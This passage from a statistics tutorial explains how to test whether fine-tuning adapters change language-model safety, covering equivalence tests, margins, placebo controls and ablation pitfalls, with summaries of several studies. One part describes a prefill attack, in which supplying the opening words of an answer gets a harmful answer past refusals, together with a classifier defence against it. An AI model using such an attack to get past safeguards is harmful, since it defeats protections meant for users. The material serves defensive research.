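Chen and colleagues chose K separately for each model. They split the six benign datasets into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways, calculated the floor from one group and counted false positives in the other. They took the smallest K that kept the average false-positive rate at or below 5%. Using a further round of cross-validation, they estimated a false-positive rate of 0.76% on new benign data.

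They also checked how much the labels depended on their choices:

- **The benign datasets.** The health dataset helped to set the floor and was also part of the forecasting test. Leaving it out of the floor changed 8 of 426 test labels, all from not emerged to emerged.
- **Small shifts.** For very stable models the floor was close to zero, so 15% of the emerged cases outside the benign datasets had shifts below one percentage point. Requiring at least one point reduced the number of emerged test cases from 95 to 90, and requiring two points reduced it to 81. Their best forecaster ranked a random emerged case above a random other case 80% of the time under the original labels, and 79% to 83% under the stricter ones.
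- **The number of answers.** They simulated new answers from each question's observed rates. At 20 answers per question, 2.2% of all labels changed, and at 80 answers, 0.5% did.

The last check is weaker than it looks because the simulation treats the observed rates as the true ones, so with more answers the simulated labels will necessarily converge on the original ones. None of the checks repeated the fine-tuning with new seeds. The Wilcoxon test uses questions as its unit of analysis, so it tests only one checkpoint, and only the floor reflects some of the variation between training runs. The estimate σ̂ is also imprecise because it comes from only six fine-tunes. If the shifts are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.5 times σ̂.

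The idea is still useful for fine-tuning experiments if the floor is calculated for the number of runs being averaged. In the invented experiment, adding the placebo lowered R's rate by 0.63 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.62 points between runs. With K = 2, the floor for a single run would be 5.9 points, and the drop from adding X would exceed it only at seed 8. An average over eight runs varies less, so its floor would be 0.63 + 2 × 2.62/√8, or about 2.5 points. The average drop from adding X was 4.56 points, well above that floor.

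A floor based on drift shows whether a change is larger than ordinary fine-tuning produces, but not whether the change matters. The team also needs a fixed minimum in percentage points, and setting it requires the same kind of judgement as setting an equivalence margin.

### A model results paragraph

Lakens's sample results sentences give each condition's mean and standard deviation, the number of participants, the test result, the interval for the difference, and an effect size with a subscript that identifies its formula. A fine-tuning paper should also state the unit of analysis, what the paired runs shared and which claim the interval supports. For contrast (c), the team could write:

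> Across eight paired training runs, R+X answered 11.4% of 200 harmful prompts (SD 1.8 points) and the placebo arm R+P answered 15.3% (SD 4.0 points). The mean paired difference was 3.94 percentage points (95% t interval 1.46 to 6.42), a relative reduction of 26%. The two arms in each pair shared a trained copy of R, and the unit of analysis was the training run. R+X had the lower rate in seven of the eight pairs; at seed 7 its rate was 1.0 point higher. An exact two-sided Wilcoxon test gave p = 0.016, or 0.031 after Holm correction for four planned contrasts. The d_z was 1.33, which can be used in power calculations. These results apply to new runs of this recipe on the same base model and prompts. The results table lists the rates for every run.

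## Showing that a difference is negligible

Contrast (d) has a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.547, so the team has no evidence that the placebo changed R's harmful-compliance rate, but this does not show that the placebo had no effect. The 95% t interval runs from −1.56 to 2.81 points, so the placebo could have made the model slightly less safe or could account for more than half of the 4.56-point drop that followed the addition of X.

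Many safety claims are claims of no difference. A developer may want to show that a customer-service fine-tune did not weaken refusals, or that a cheaper training method is as safe as an expensive one. A non-significant result is poor support for such claims because small, noisy experiments often produce one even when there is a real difference. An experiment with two training seeds and ten graded prompts, for example, could easily miss a real drop in refusals.

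Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model, usually one stored with less precise weights, performs as well as the original. None came with a limit, stated in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equal.

### Two one-sided tests

In an equivalence test, the researchers first choose an equivalence margin, Δ. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least Δ in one direction or the other, and they have to reject it before they can claim equivalence. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks each direction separately. If d̄ is the mean paired difference and SE its standard error, the two t statistics are

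against a true difference of −Δ or lower: t = (d̄ + Δ) / SE

against a true difference of Δ or higher: t = (Δ − d̄) / SE

For contrast (d), the standard error is 0.92 points. With a margin of 2 points, t is 2.84 in the lower test (p = 0.013) and 1.49 in the upper test (p = 0.090). The team must reject both null hypotheses to claim equivalence, so the larger p-value is the overall result, and it is inconclusive. With a margin of 3 points, the p-values are 0.003 and 0.019, so the team can claim equivalence.

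The team does not need to correct for running two tests. As *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, at most one of the two null hypotheses can be true, because the difference can't be below −Δ and above Δ at once.

The same decision follows from checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each one-sided test uses 5% at its own end. For contrast (d) it is

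0.63 ± 1.895 × 0.92 = −1.13 to 2.38

so any margin above 2.38 points gives equivalence. An inconclusive result does not mean that the arms differ by more than the margin. To show that, the whole interval would have to lie outside it, as it does for contrast (b) with a 3-point margin (3.61 to 5.52).

Equivalence tests are also useful in very large experiments, where even trivial differences can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, used them for this reason on more than 11,000 paired trials.

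Pseudoreplication is especially dangerous here because it makes the interval too narrow, and so makes equivalence easier to claim. Suppose R alone and R+P disagree on 9% of the prompts in every run. Treating the 1,600 prompt-level scores as independent would give a 90% interval from about −0.6 to 1.9 points, and the team would wrongly claim equivalence at the 2-point margin. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) avoided this problem in a comparison across ten models by first averaging over each model's seeds, which left ten differences to test.

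A narrow margin also takes more runs. If the placebo had no effect, the team would have about an 80% chance of showing equivalence with eight runs at a margin of 3 points, but only about a 30% chance at 2 points. Raising that chance to about 80% would take 16 runs.

### Non-inferiority

Sometimes only a loss of safety matters. For example, a developer switching to a cheaper method won't mind if it turns out to be safer. A non-inferiority test suits such cases because it uses only the one-sided test that can rule out a loss of Δ or more.

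For contrast (d), a negative difference would mean that the placebo made the model answer more harmful prompts. The lower end of the 90% interval is −1.13, so the team can rule out that the placebo raised the rate by 2 points or more. R+P is therefore non-inferior to R alone at the 2-point margin (p = 0.013). The equivalence test at that margin was inconclusive because the team can't rule out that the placebo lowered the rate by 2 points or more.

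That would be enough for a claim that the extra training did no damage, but not for a claim that the placebo did nothing. The team should decide which claim to test before seeing the results. Otherwise it could present a failed equivalence test as a successful non-inferiority test.

### Bayesian alternatives

A Bayesian analysis directly gives the probability that the difference is negligible. If the team starts by treating all differences as equally likely, the true difference in contrast (d) has about a 90% probability of being between −2 and 2 points, and about a 98% probability of being between −3 and 3 points.

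Another option is a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data and can therefore favour the hypothesis of no effect. If the alternative is a normal distribution of possible effects centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, the hypothesis of no effect predicts the data about 3.6 times as well. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the factor is only 1.3. Both figures treat the standard error as known. Because the result depends on the standard deviation chosen for the alternative, the team would have to justify that choice just as it has to justify a margin.

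### Choosing the margin

Anyone who saw the interval for contrast (d) before choosing a margin could pick one that gives the conclusion they want. For example, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differed in how they route text to their experts. With a margin of 0.02 in loss, 5 of the 10 pairs of models were equivalent, and with a margin of 0.03, all 10 were.

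A team that did not set a margin can still report the smallest margin its data would support, which is 2.38 points for contrast (d). *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls these figures exclusion bounds because they rule out larger effects but don't show that smaller ones are negligible. If a bound is wider than any defensible margin, the paper treats the result as inconclusive.

The best justification for a margin is usually the harm that a difference of that size would cause in use. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a day similar to the test prompts. Each percentage-point increase means 100 more harmful answers a day, so a 2-point margin allows up to 200 more. That might be tolerable for insults, but not for instructions for making a weapon. The starting rate also matters, because a rise of 2 points would increase R's rate of 15.94% by about an eighth but make a rate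 of 0.5% five times as high.

Researchers can also base the margin on how much results vary between seeds. The standard deviation of R's rate across its eight seeds is 2.6 points, so a developer who retrains R already accepts changes of about that size. But this method gives noisier recipes wider margins. It also treats a shift that affects every run as if it were random variation, which averages out over many runs.

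*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that. However, a consistent 3-point loss could still matter to readers.

A regulator or developer may already have set a tolerance. If a developer's release rule allows at most 18% harmful compliance on these prompts, R leaves room for a rise of about 2 points. Drug trials commonly require a new treatment to keep at least half of the established treatment's benefit, using a cautious estimate of that benefit. For a cheaper replacement for X, the cautious estimate could be 3.4 points, the lower end of the 95% interval for contrast (b). The non-inferiority margin would then be half of that, or 1.7 points.

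The margin should also be smaller than the effect the researchers want to rule out. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when extended reasoning fails, reported equivalence within 5 points based on three paired runs. But 5 points was also its threshold for the effect it was testing for, and the paper acknowledges that its result is compatible with an effect of that size.

Even a sensible margin can fail if developers apply it repeatedly. If a developer fine-tunes a model five times and accepts a rise of just under 2 points each time, the final model could be almost 10 points worse than the original even though it passed every test. Comparing each new version with the original model as well as its predecessor would reveal the accumulated rise.

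### LoRA and full fine-tuning

In October 2026, Alderete and colleagues published an equivalence test of LoRA against full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights. They trained a small model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, using 15 seeds per method. They compared the methods on balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on safe prompts and accuracy on unsafe prompts.

They fixed a margin of 2 points before any run because a single run's score on the 1,709 test prompts had a standard error of about 0.9 points, making the margin roughly two standard errors. By this reasoning, a test set four times as large would have halved the margin, although misclassifying a prompt would have had the same consequences.

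Full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%. The 90% interval for the difference excluded zero, so full fine-tuning was probably better. The interval also crossed the margin for a negligible difference, so the test was inconclusive about whether the advantage was negligible.

The learning rates for both methods had been based on earlier research. Alderete and colleagues then tried six learning rates for each method on a separate set of prompts. Both methods did best at a quarter of the original rate, though the original rate had hurt LoRA much more. They repeated the comparison at the new rates, with 15 seeds per method and the same margin.

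| Learning rates | Full fine-tuning minus LoRA, in points | 90% interval | Margin of 1 | Margin of 2 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.06 | 1.17 to 2.95 | not equivalent | inconclusive | equivalent |
| Tuned | −0.37 | −0.75 to 0.00 | equivalent | equivalent | equivalent |

They added the verdicts for margins of 1 and 3 points after seeing the results. With the original learning rates, each margin gives a different verdict, so the margin they fixed in advance determined what they could conclude.

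Alderete and colleagues do not claim that the follow-up replaces the first test, because they had not planned a test that compared the two verdicts. They also limit the tuned result to the encoder, a type of model that reads a whole prompt and does not generate text. They did not run the same search for the decoder, a text-generating model of the same size. When they trained the decoder on the safe-or-unsafe labels alone, full fine-tuning led by 2.65 to 2.75 points.

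The equivalence result also covers only accuracy on prompts from the dataset used for training. With the original learning rates, the LoRA encoder wrongly flagged 37.9% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 27.1% for full fine-tuning. Those rates varied so much between seeds that a test with a 2-point margin would have had almost no chance of showing equivalence.

Two models can have equivalent average scores and still behave differently on individual prompts. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models. In 145 of them, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those, they answered different questions correctly.

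### Null tests and positive controls

Random noise widens the interval and makes equivalence harder to show, but an insensitive measurement makes it easier. A judge that labelled every response as a refusal would make any two models look identical, as would a bug that prevented the adapter from loading. Researchers therefore need to check that their procedure finds no difference when none exists and detects a known difference.

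*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also from October 2026, included both checks. It measured whether fine-tuning changed a model's stable tendencies, such as accepting oversight or seeking resources that its task does not require. The study's term for the second is self-interest.

For the null test, each of 40 model versions answered every question twice. The true difference between two samples from the same model is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero by chance. On the self-interest questions, 2 of the 40 intervals did. The useless judge described above would also pass this test, so the study needed a positive control. It compared a copy of Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on subtly harmful medical advice with a copy fine-tuned on correct advice. On the self-interest questions, the harmful copy's share of aligned answers was 12.1 points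 lower (95% interval 7.9 to 16.5).

When three quarters of the training advice was harmful, the model gave 1.2 points fewer aligned answers than the copy trained on correct advice, with a 90% interval from 2.9 points fewer to 0.9 points more. The study reports a bound of 2.9 points on the decrease and compares it with a reference value of 5 points. It fixed neither its bounds nor the reference value before the measurements, so the bounds are exclusion bounds. The 2.9-point bound may also be too small, because the two versions ran on different server instances, which could shift results by up to about 3 points.

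The bound also applies only when the model's step-by-step reasoning is switched on. With reasoning off, the same weights gave 30.4 points fewer aligned answers than the version trained on correct advice. A developer who tested only the default setting could have declared the fine-tune harmless and then deployed the model with reasoning disabled to save money.

The method came from an earlier study that did fix its margin in advance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, tested ways of making models cheaper to run and set a margin of 0.3 points on a 7-point quality scale. One null test used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the full model checks it. The checking rule should leave the distribution of outputs unchanged, so any measured difference points to a fault in the software. The test exposed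 two such faults during development.

In the final experiment, the same null test on a Llama model gave a difference of −0.14 points, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. The difference was statistically significant but within the margin. Kaplan reports it as a small effect of unknown cause.

The positive controls were two shortcuts that had lowered quality by 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier tests. In the new experiment, which generated text differently and included harder problems, they lowered it by 1.07 and 1.67 points. The procedure detected both shortcuts and ranked them correctly, but the losses were larger than before.

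In the invented experiment, contrast (b) can serve as a positive control for contrast (d), because it uses the same prompts and judge and shows that they can detect a drop of 4.56 points. To check sensitivity to an effect nearer the 2-point margin, the team could train a weaker version of X with only some of the decisions shuffled.

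## Deciding whether an adapter is load-bearing

The placebo divided the 4.56-point drop from adding X (contrast b) into 0.63 points for the extra training (d) and 3.94 points for which prompts X learned to refuse (c). The second part is about 86% of the total:

3.94 / 4.56 = 0.86

This percentage is much less precise than it looks. At seed 6, R lost 7.5 points when the placebo replaced X and only 3.5 when X was removed, a share of 214%. At seed 7 the share was −40%. Fieller's method, which gives a confidence interval for the ratio of two averages, puts the overall share between 36% and 135%. A share above 100% would mean the placebo made R less safe. The team should report the two differences with their intervals and treat the 86% as a rough description.

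### The two comparisons

An adapter is load-bearing if the safety gain shrinks by an amount that matters when the adapter's specific content is missing. Showing this requires a larger safety gain with the adapter than both without it (b) and with its placebo (c).

If R+X beat only R alone, the extra training could explain the gain. If it beat only R+P, the placebo might have done damage.

X passes both comparisons, with Wilcoxon p-values of 0.0078 and 0.0156. The team doesn't need to correct these for multiple testing because the claim requires X to pass both. The placebo comparison is harder to pass because its standard error is 1.05 points, compared with 0.50 for the other. That error is larger mostly because the placebo's effect varies a lot between runs.

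The content also has to matter enough. If the team had decided in advance that X's lesson must be worth more than 1 point, it could test the difference against 1 instead of zero:

t = (3.94 − 1) / 1.05 = 2.80

The one-sided p-value is 0.013, so X counts as load-bearing. With a minimum of 2 points, t is 1.85 and p is 0.054, so X narrowly fails the test. The best estimate is 3.94 points, but eight runs are not quite enough to rule out a true value below 2.

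### A placebo test of code repair

İşcan preregistered both comparisons for the code-repair study. The adapter trained on real error reports had to solve at least four more of the 40 tasks than the model without an adapter (the signal gate). It also had to solve at least four more than the placebo adapter, which was trained on mismatched reports (the content gate). İşcan would run the programs on a second, hidden set of tests only if the adapter passed both gates.

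The real adapter failed both gates. Its 8 solved tasks only tied with the model without an adapter, and the placebo solved 10. The table counts the tasks on which the results differed:

| Comparison | Solved only with the real adapter | Solved only without it | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real adapter against no adapter | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Real adapter against placebo | 1 | 3 | −2 |

İşcan had ruled out some simple explanations for the failure. Turning the adapter on changed the model's output, so the software had loaded it. On 12 control tasks, the model solved 4 with the adapter and 3 without it, which gave no sign that training had damaged its existing skills. Training loss had also fallen to about 0.002 or less for both adapters. İşcan considers this consistent with memorizing the examples without learning anything that carries over to new tasks, but the experiment can't distinguish that from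 other explanations, such as too little variety in the training tasks.

İşcan does not claim that the real adapter and the model without one are equivalent. The plan set no equivalence margin and treated a tie as a failure to confirm a benefit. The data also do not rule out a sizeable difference. With eight disagreements split evenly over 40 tasks, a rough 95% interval runs from 14 points worse to 14 points better, or five to six tasks in either direction. The reported p-value of 1.0 adds no information, because İşcan's one-sided test gives 1.0 for every tie and every result in the wrong direction.

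İşcan also doesn't claim that the placebo was better. The placebo's lead over the real adapter rests on four disagreements, and a two-sided test on them would give a p-value of 0.63. (İşcan reports six to eight disagreements per comparison, but the counts for this one add up to four.) Against the model without an adapter, the placebo won six disagreements and lost four. The study describes one training run per adapter, so even a clear lead would have applied only to those two checkpoints.

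The study's other experiment, which put the error reports in the prompt, shows why the content gate is useful. The model solved 10 tasks with the reports, against 7 for the baseline. That lead met the planned threshold of three but was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). With a placebo prompt that left out the error information, the model solved 12. Without that placebo, İşcan might have credited the error reports with three extra tasks.

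The gates set a minimum size for the difference but require little evidence that it is real. A net lead of four tasks can never be significant at the 0.05 level in an exact one-sided test, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, when all four disagreements favour the adapter. A team that adopts this rule should require both a minimum difference and a significant test result.

### Comparing two verdicts

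In the invented experiment, adding X had a significant effect and adding the placebo did not. This alone does not show that X works better than the placebo, as Gelman and Stern (2006) explain in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

One experiment can look like strong evidence and another like none, even when chance could easily explain the difference between their effects. *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses* (Gelman, 2016) gives an example with two independent, equally precise experiments, one with p = 0.005 and the other with p = 0.2. Their effects are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, so they differ by 1.5, and the standard error of that difference is √2, or about 1.4.

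The same thing could happen with X if it lowered the rate by 2.5 points and the placebo lowered it by 2.0, with the same standard errors as in the real table. X's effect would be significant (p = 0.002) and the placebo's would not (p = 0.07). But the difference between the two effects would be half a point, with a standard error of 1.05 and a p-value of 0.65.

The remedy is to test the difference itself. For X and the placebo, that test is contrast (c), because the rate for R alone cancels out:

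(R − R+X) − (R − R+P) = R+P − R+X

For two independent experiments, such as the same adapter on two base models, the test statistic is

z = (difference 1 − difference 2) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

with a t distribution instead of the normal one if there are only a few runs. Suppose X lowered the rate by 3.0 points on a second base model, with a standard error of 1.5. With eight runs, that would not be significant (p = 0.09). But it would differ from the original 4.56 by 1.56 points, with a standard error of 1.58, so the team could not say that X works on one model and fails on the other.

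Pointing out this mistake doesn't always get it corrected. Gelman (2015) published a letter from Florian Wickelmaier, who had found it in a *Cognition* article and submitted a comment. The journal rejected the comment.

### Necessary, sufficient and interacting components

The placebo shows whether X's content matters when R is present. To find out whether X needs R, the team would have to train X directly on the base model. Suppose this new arm answered 36.0% of the harmful prompts:

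| | Without X | With X | Effect of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without R | 41.0% | 36.0% | −5.0 points |
| With R | 15.94% | 11.38% | −4.56 points |

Two components interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Here the interaction is 5.0 − 4.56 = 0.44 points, so the two effects are nearly additive. If the X-only arm also had eight runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the interaction's standard error would be about 0.87 points and its 95% interval would run from about −1.4 to 2.3. The team could not rule out a modest interaction in either direction.

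Whether a component is necessary or sufficient depends on how much harmful compliance the developer allows. If the limit is 18%, R is sufficient and X is unnecessary. If the limit is 12%, only R+X meets it, so both components are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. Calling an adapter "necessary for safety" therefore means little without a stated limit.

The interaction also depends on the scale:

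| Scale | Effect of X without R | Effect of X with R | Where X looks stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −5.0 | −4.56 | without R |
| Relative change | −12% | −29% | with R |
| Odds | × 0.81 | × 0.68 | with R |

Without R, X multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by 0.81, from 0.695 to 0.563. If X had the same proportional effect on the odds in a model with R, the rate of harmful answers would fall from 15.94% to 13.3%. It actually fell to 11.38%, so R seems to make X more effective when the effect is measured in odds, though very slightly less effective when it is measured in percentage points.

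A developer who wants to know how many harmful answers X would prevent should use percentage points. Statistical models of yes-or-no answers usually work in odds. A researcher who reports only such a model's interaction term could therefore claim that the adapters reinforce each other, even though removing X adds about the same number of harmful answers with or without R. The team should choose the scale in advance and publish all four rates. A reversal, in which X lowers the rate with R and raises it without R, is easier to interpret because it would appear on all three scales.

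### When a needed component looks unnecessary

Redundancy can hide a component's role. Suppose that with adapter R alone, a model answers 16% of the harmful prompts, and that two other adapters, X and Y, both teach it to recognize disguised requests. Adding either one lowers the rate to 11%, and adding both lowers it to 10.5%. Removing either X or Y from the full model then raises the rate by only half a point, so a team that removed one at a time might conclude that neither matters. But removing both raises it by 5.5 points. If components could plausibly do the same job, the team needs to remove them together as well as separately.

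Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, looked for this kind of pattern inside a model. Lee trained a LoRA adapter for Google's Gemma-3-1b on questions about boiling water reactors, then picked the six neurons in the last feed-forward layer whose average activity had changed most. Lee scored the answers with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

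Training raised the score from 0.027 to 0.150. Silencing all six neurons lowered it to 0.139, a statistically significant drop. Silencing each one alone had a significant effect for only two. Lee interprets this as consistent with the neurons working together as a circuit.

But this compares significance verdicts, the mistake that Gelman and Stern describe. Even if the neurons don't interact, six small losses could be undetectable separately but detectable together. To establish redundancy, Lee would have to show that silencing the group lowers the score by more than the sum of the six separate losses. Lee scored each question separately, so it should be possible to calculate this difference for every question and test it. Silencing six random neurons from the same layer would also show how much damage to expect from silencing any six.

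Removing the six neurons together undoes only 0.011 of the improvement, about 9% of what training added. Even if they do form a circuit, most of the improvement remains without them.

Adapters trained together can come to depend on each other's errors. Suppose the right total amount of refusal is 1, and one adapter contributes 3 while the other contributes −2. Removing either would leave the total far from 1, but one adapter trained alone might have learned to contribute exactly 1. To test whether the training recipe needs an adapter, the team should therefore retrain without it instead of switching it off.

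### Where researchers switch the adapter off

An ablation can also test a narrower question than it seems to. When chat models refuse, they usually do so at the start of an answer, so an attacker can often get a harmful answer by supplying its first few hundred words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against this. At regular intervals, the software temporarily branches the conversation and inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. A simple classifier then reads the model's internal state at those markers and stops the answer if it looks harmful.

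To test whether the defence survives fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B on either harmless instructions or harmful answers. They always kept the adapter on while the model wrote its answer, and compared results with the adapter on and off in the temporary branch. Refusal rates against these attacks were almost identical, and they conclude that the classifier relies on safety information already present in the original model.

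This does not show that the adapter had little effect on the model's behaviour, because nobody switched it off while the model was writing. Fine-tuning could change behaviour in these experiments, since 50 training steps on harmless instructions cut another defence's refusal rate from 90% to 10% when the attacker supplied 100 tokens.

The test may not have fully removed the adapter from the branch either. The method normally reuses the model's stored computations for the preceding text to save time. If the test did the same, the adapter still influenced those computations, and switching it off affected only the inserted markers.

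The results were also less uniform for other kinds of attack. In one test on Gemma, 34% of attacks succeeded with the adapter on in the branch and 16% with it off. In another, 18% succeeded with it on and 36% with it off. These are the largest gaps among 64 comparisons, and each rate appears to come from only 50 prompts, so chance could explain much of the gaps. Averaged over all 32 Gemma comparisons, the success rate was 10.6% with the adapter on and 9.5% with it off. Turning it off made little difference on average, but Zhang and colleagues set no equivalence margin, and the individual results are too noisy to call the two settings interchangeable.

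### When damage looks like a safety effect

An adapter that breaks a model can lower its harmful-compliance rate. Suppose X taught the model nothing about harm and turned 29% of all its answers into nonsense. R's rate would fall from 15.94% to about 11.4%, the same drop as in contrast (b). The team would see the damage on harmless prompts, where 29% of the answers would also be nonsense, but would miss it if they tested only harmful ones. The placebo doesn't rule this out, because P might not have damaged the model in the same way.

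Damage can also make a model look more dangerous. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 safety questions (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). One dataset, ARC, consists of school science questions that the model answers with a single letter. After training on it, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers 48.7% of the time, up from 27.0%, according to Meta's Llama Guard classifier.

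When the researchers read the responses, they found that models trained on this kind of data often answered safety questions with a single letter or word too. Llama Guard classified many of these answers as unsafe. A judge that checks for compliance might have made the opposite mistake and counted the damaged model's answers as refusals.

They recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text, and incoherent text usually scores high. They acknowledge that perplexity is a limited measure of general ability. In the invented experiment, the team could add a set of ordinary tasks and read a random sample of answers from each arm.

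Measuring ability can also change which version of a method looks best. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a trained adapter to preserve the model's original safety training. These are the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems:

| Version | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, chosen for safety | 49.7% | 2.5% |
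| SafeLoRA, chosen for accuracy | 67.8% | 3.2% |

A team that measured only harm would choose the second version and lose almost 19 points of accuracy. The third version has most of the safety benefit and loses almost no accuracy. The researchers chose each version from several settings and training lengths, so the lowest harm rate is probably a little too low.

Over-refusal needs its own measurement, because a model can stay coherent and capable while refusing too much. Zhang and colleagues compared their classifier with a defence that asks the model whether its previous answer was harmful. On Gemma, the self-questioning defence stopped 99.2% of one set of attacks but also flagged 20.6% of harmless prompts containing alarming words. The classifier stopped 100% of the same attacks and flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts.

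For X, the most relevant harmless prompts are those that resemble disguised harmful requests, since X is supposed to tell the two apart. If R+X refuses more of these harmless prompts than R+P does, some of the 3.94 points may come from greater caution instead of better recognition. The team should set a limit on this increase in advance and use a non-inferiority test to test whether the increase stays within it.

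### How far the conclusion extends

The choice of prompts can reverse a result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues drew their safety questions from four sources. After training on mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on one source, SORRY-Bench, but less safe on another, BeaverTails-Intent. SafeLoRA's effect also varied by model. It made both Llama models safer on most datasets. But on a set of science problems, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave more harmful answers than ordinary LoRA (9.7% against 5.7%) and was slightly less accurate.

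The conclusion about X is therefore limited to one base model and 200 prompts. İşcan similarly limits the results to small frozen code models, difficult Python tasks and the public tests. To claim that X is load-bearing more generally, the team would need to repeat both comparisons on other base models and on prompts from other sources, then test whether the effects differ instead of counting how many are significant.

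The table below gives the strongest conclusion each pattern of results supports. If X passes the checks on ability, coherence and over-refusal, it belongs in the first row if the minimum is 1 point and in the second row if the minimum is 2 points.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| X beats its absence, and beats its placebo by more than the minimum set in advance | X is load-bearing for this outcome, base model and set of prompts |
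| X beats both, but its lead over the placebo could be below the minimum | X's content contributes, possibly by too little to matter |
| X beats its absence, and the comparison with the placebo is inconclusive | Adding X helps, but the reason could be its content or the extra training |
| X beats its absence and is equivalent to its placebo | Adding X helps, but its specific content makes at most a negligible difference |
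| X beats its placebo but not its absence | X has no demonstrated benefit, and the placebo may have done damage |
| X beats neither, and the intervals are wide | The experiment is inconclusive |
| X is equivalent to its absence | X adds at most a negligible amount to this model, though another component may be doing the same job |
| X beats both, but the model also gets worse on harmless prompts | X changes the model, but some or all of the safety gain may come from damage or over-refusal |
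| Removing one of two jointly trained adapters breaks the model | The finished model relies on that adapter, but the recipe may not need it |
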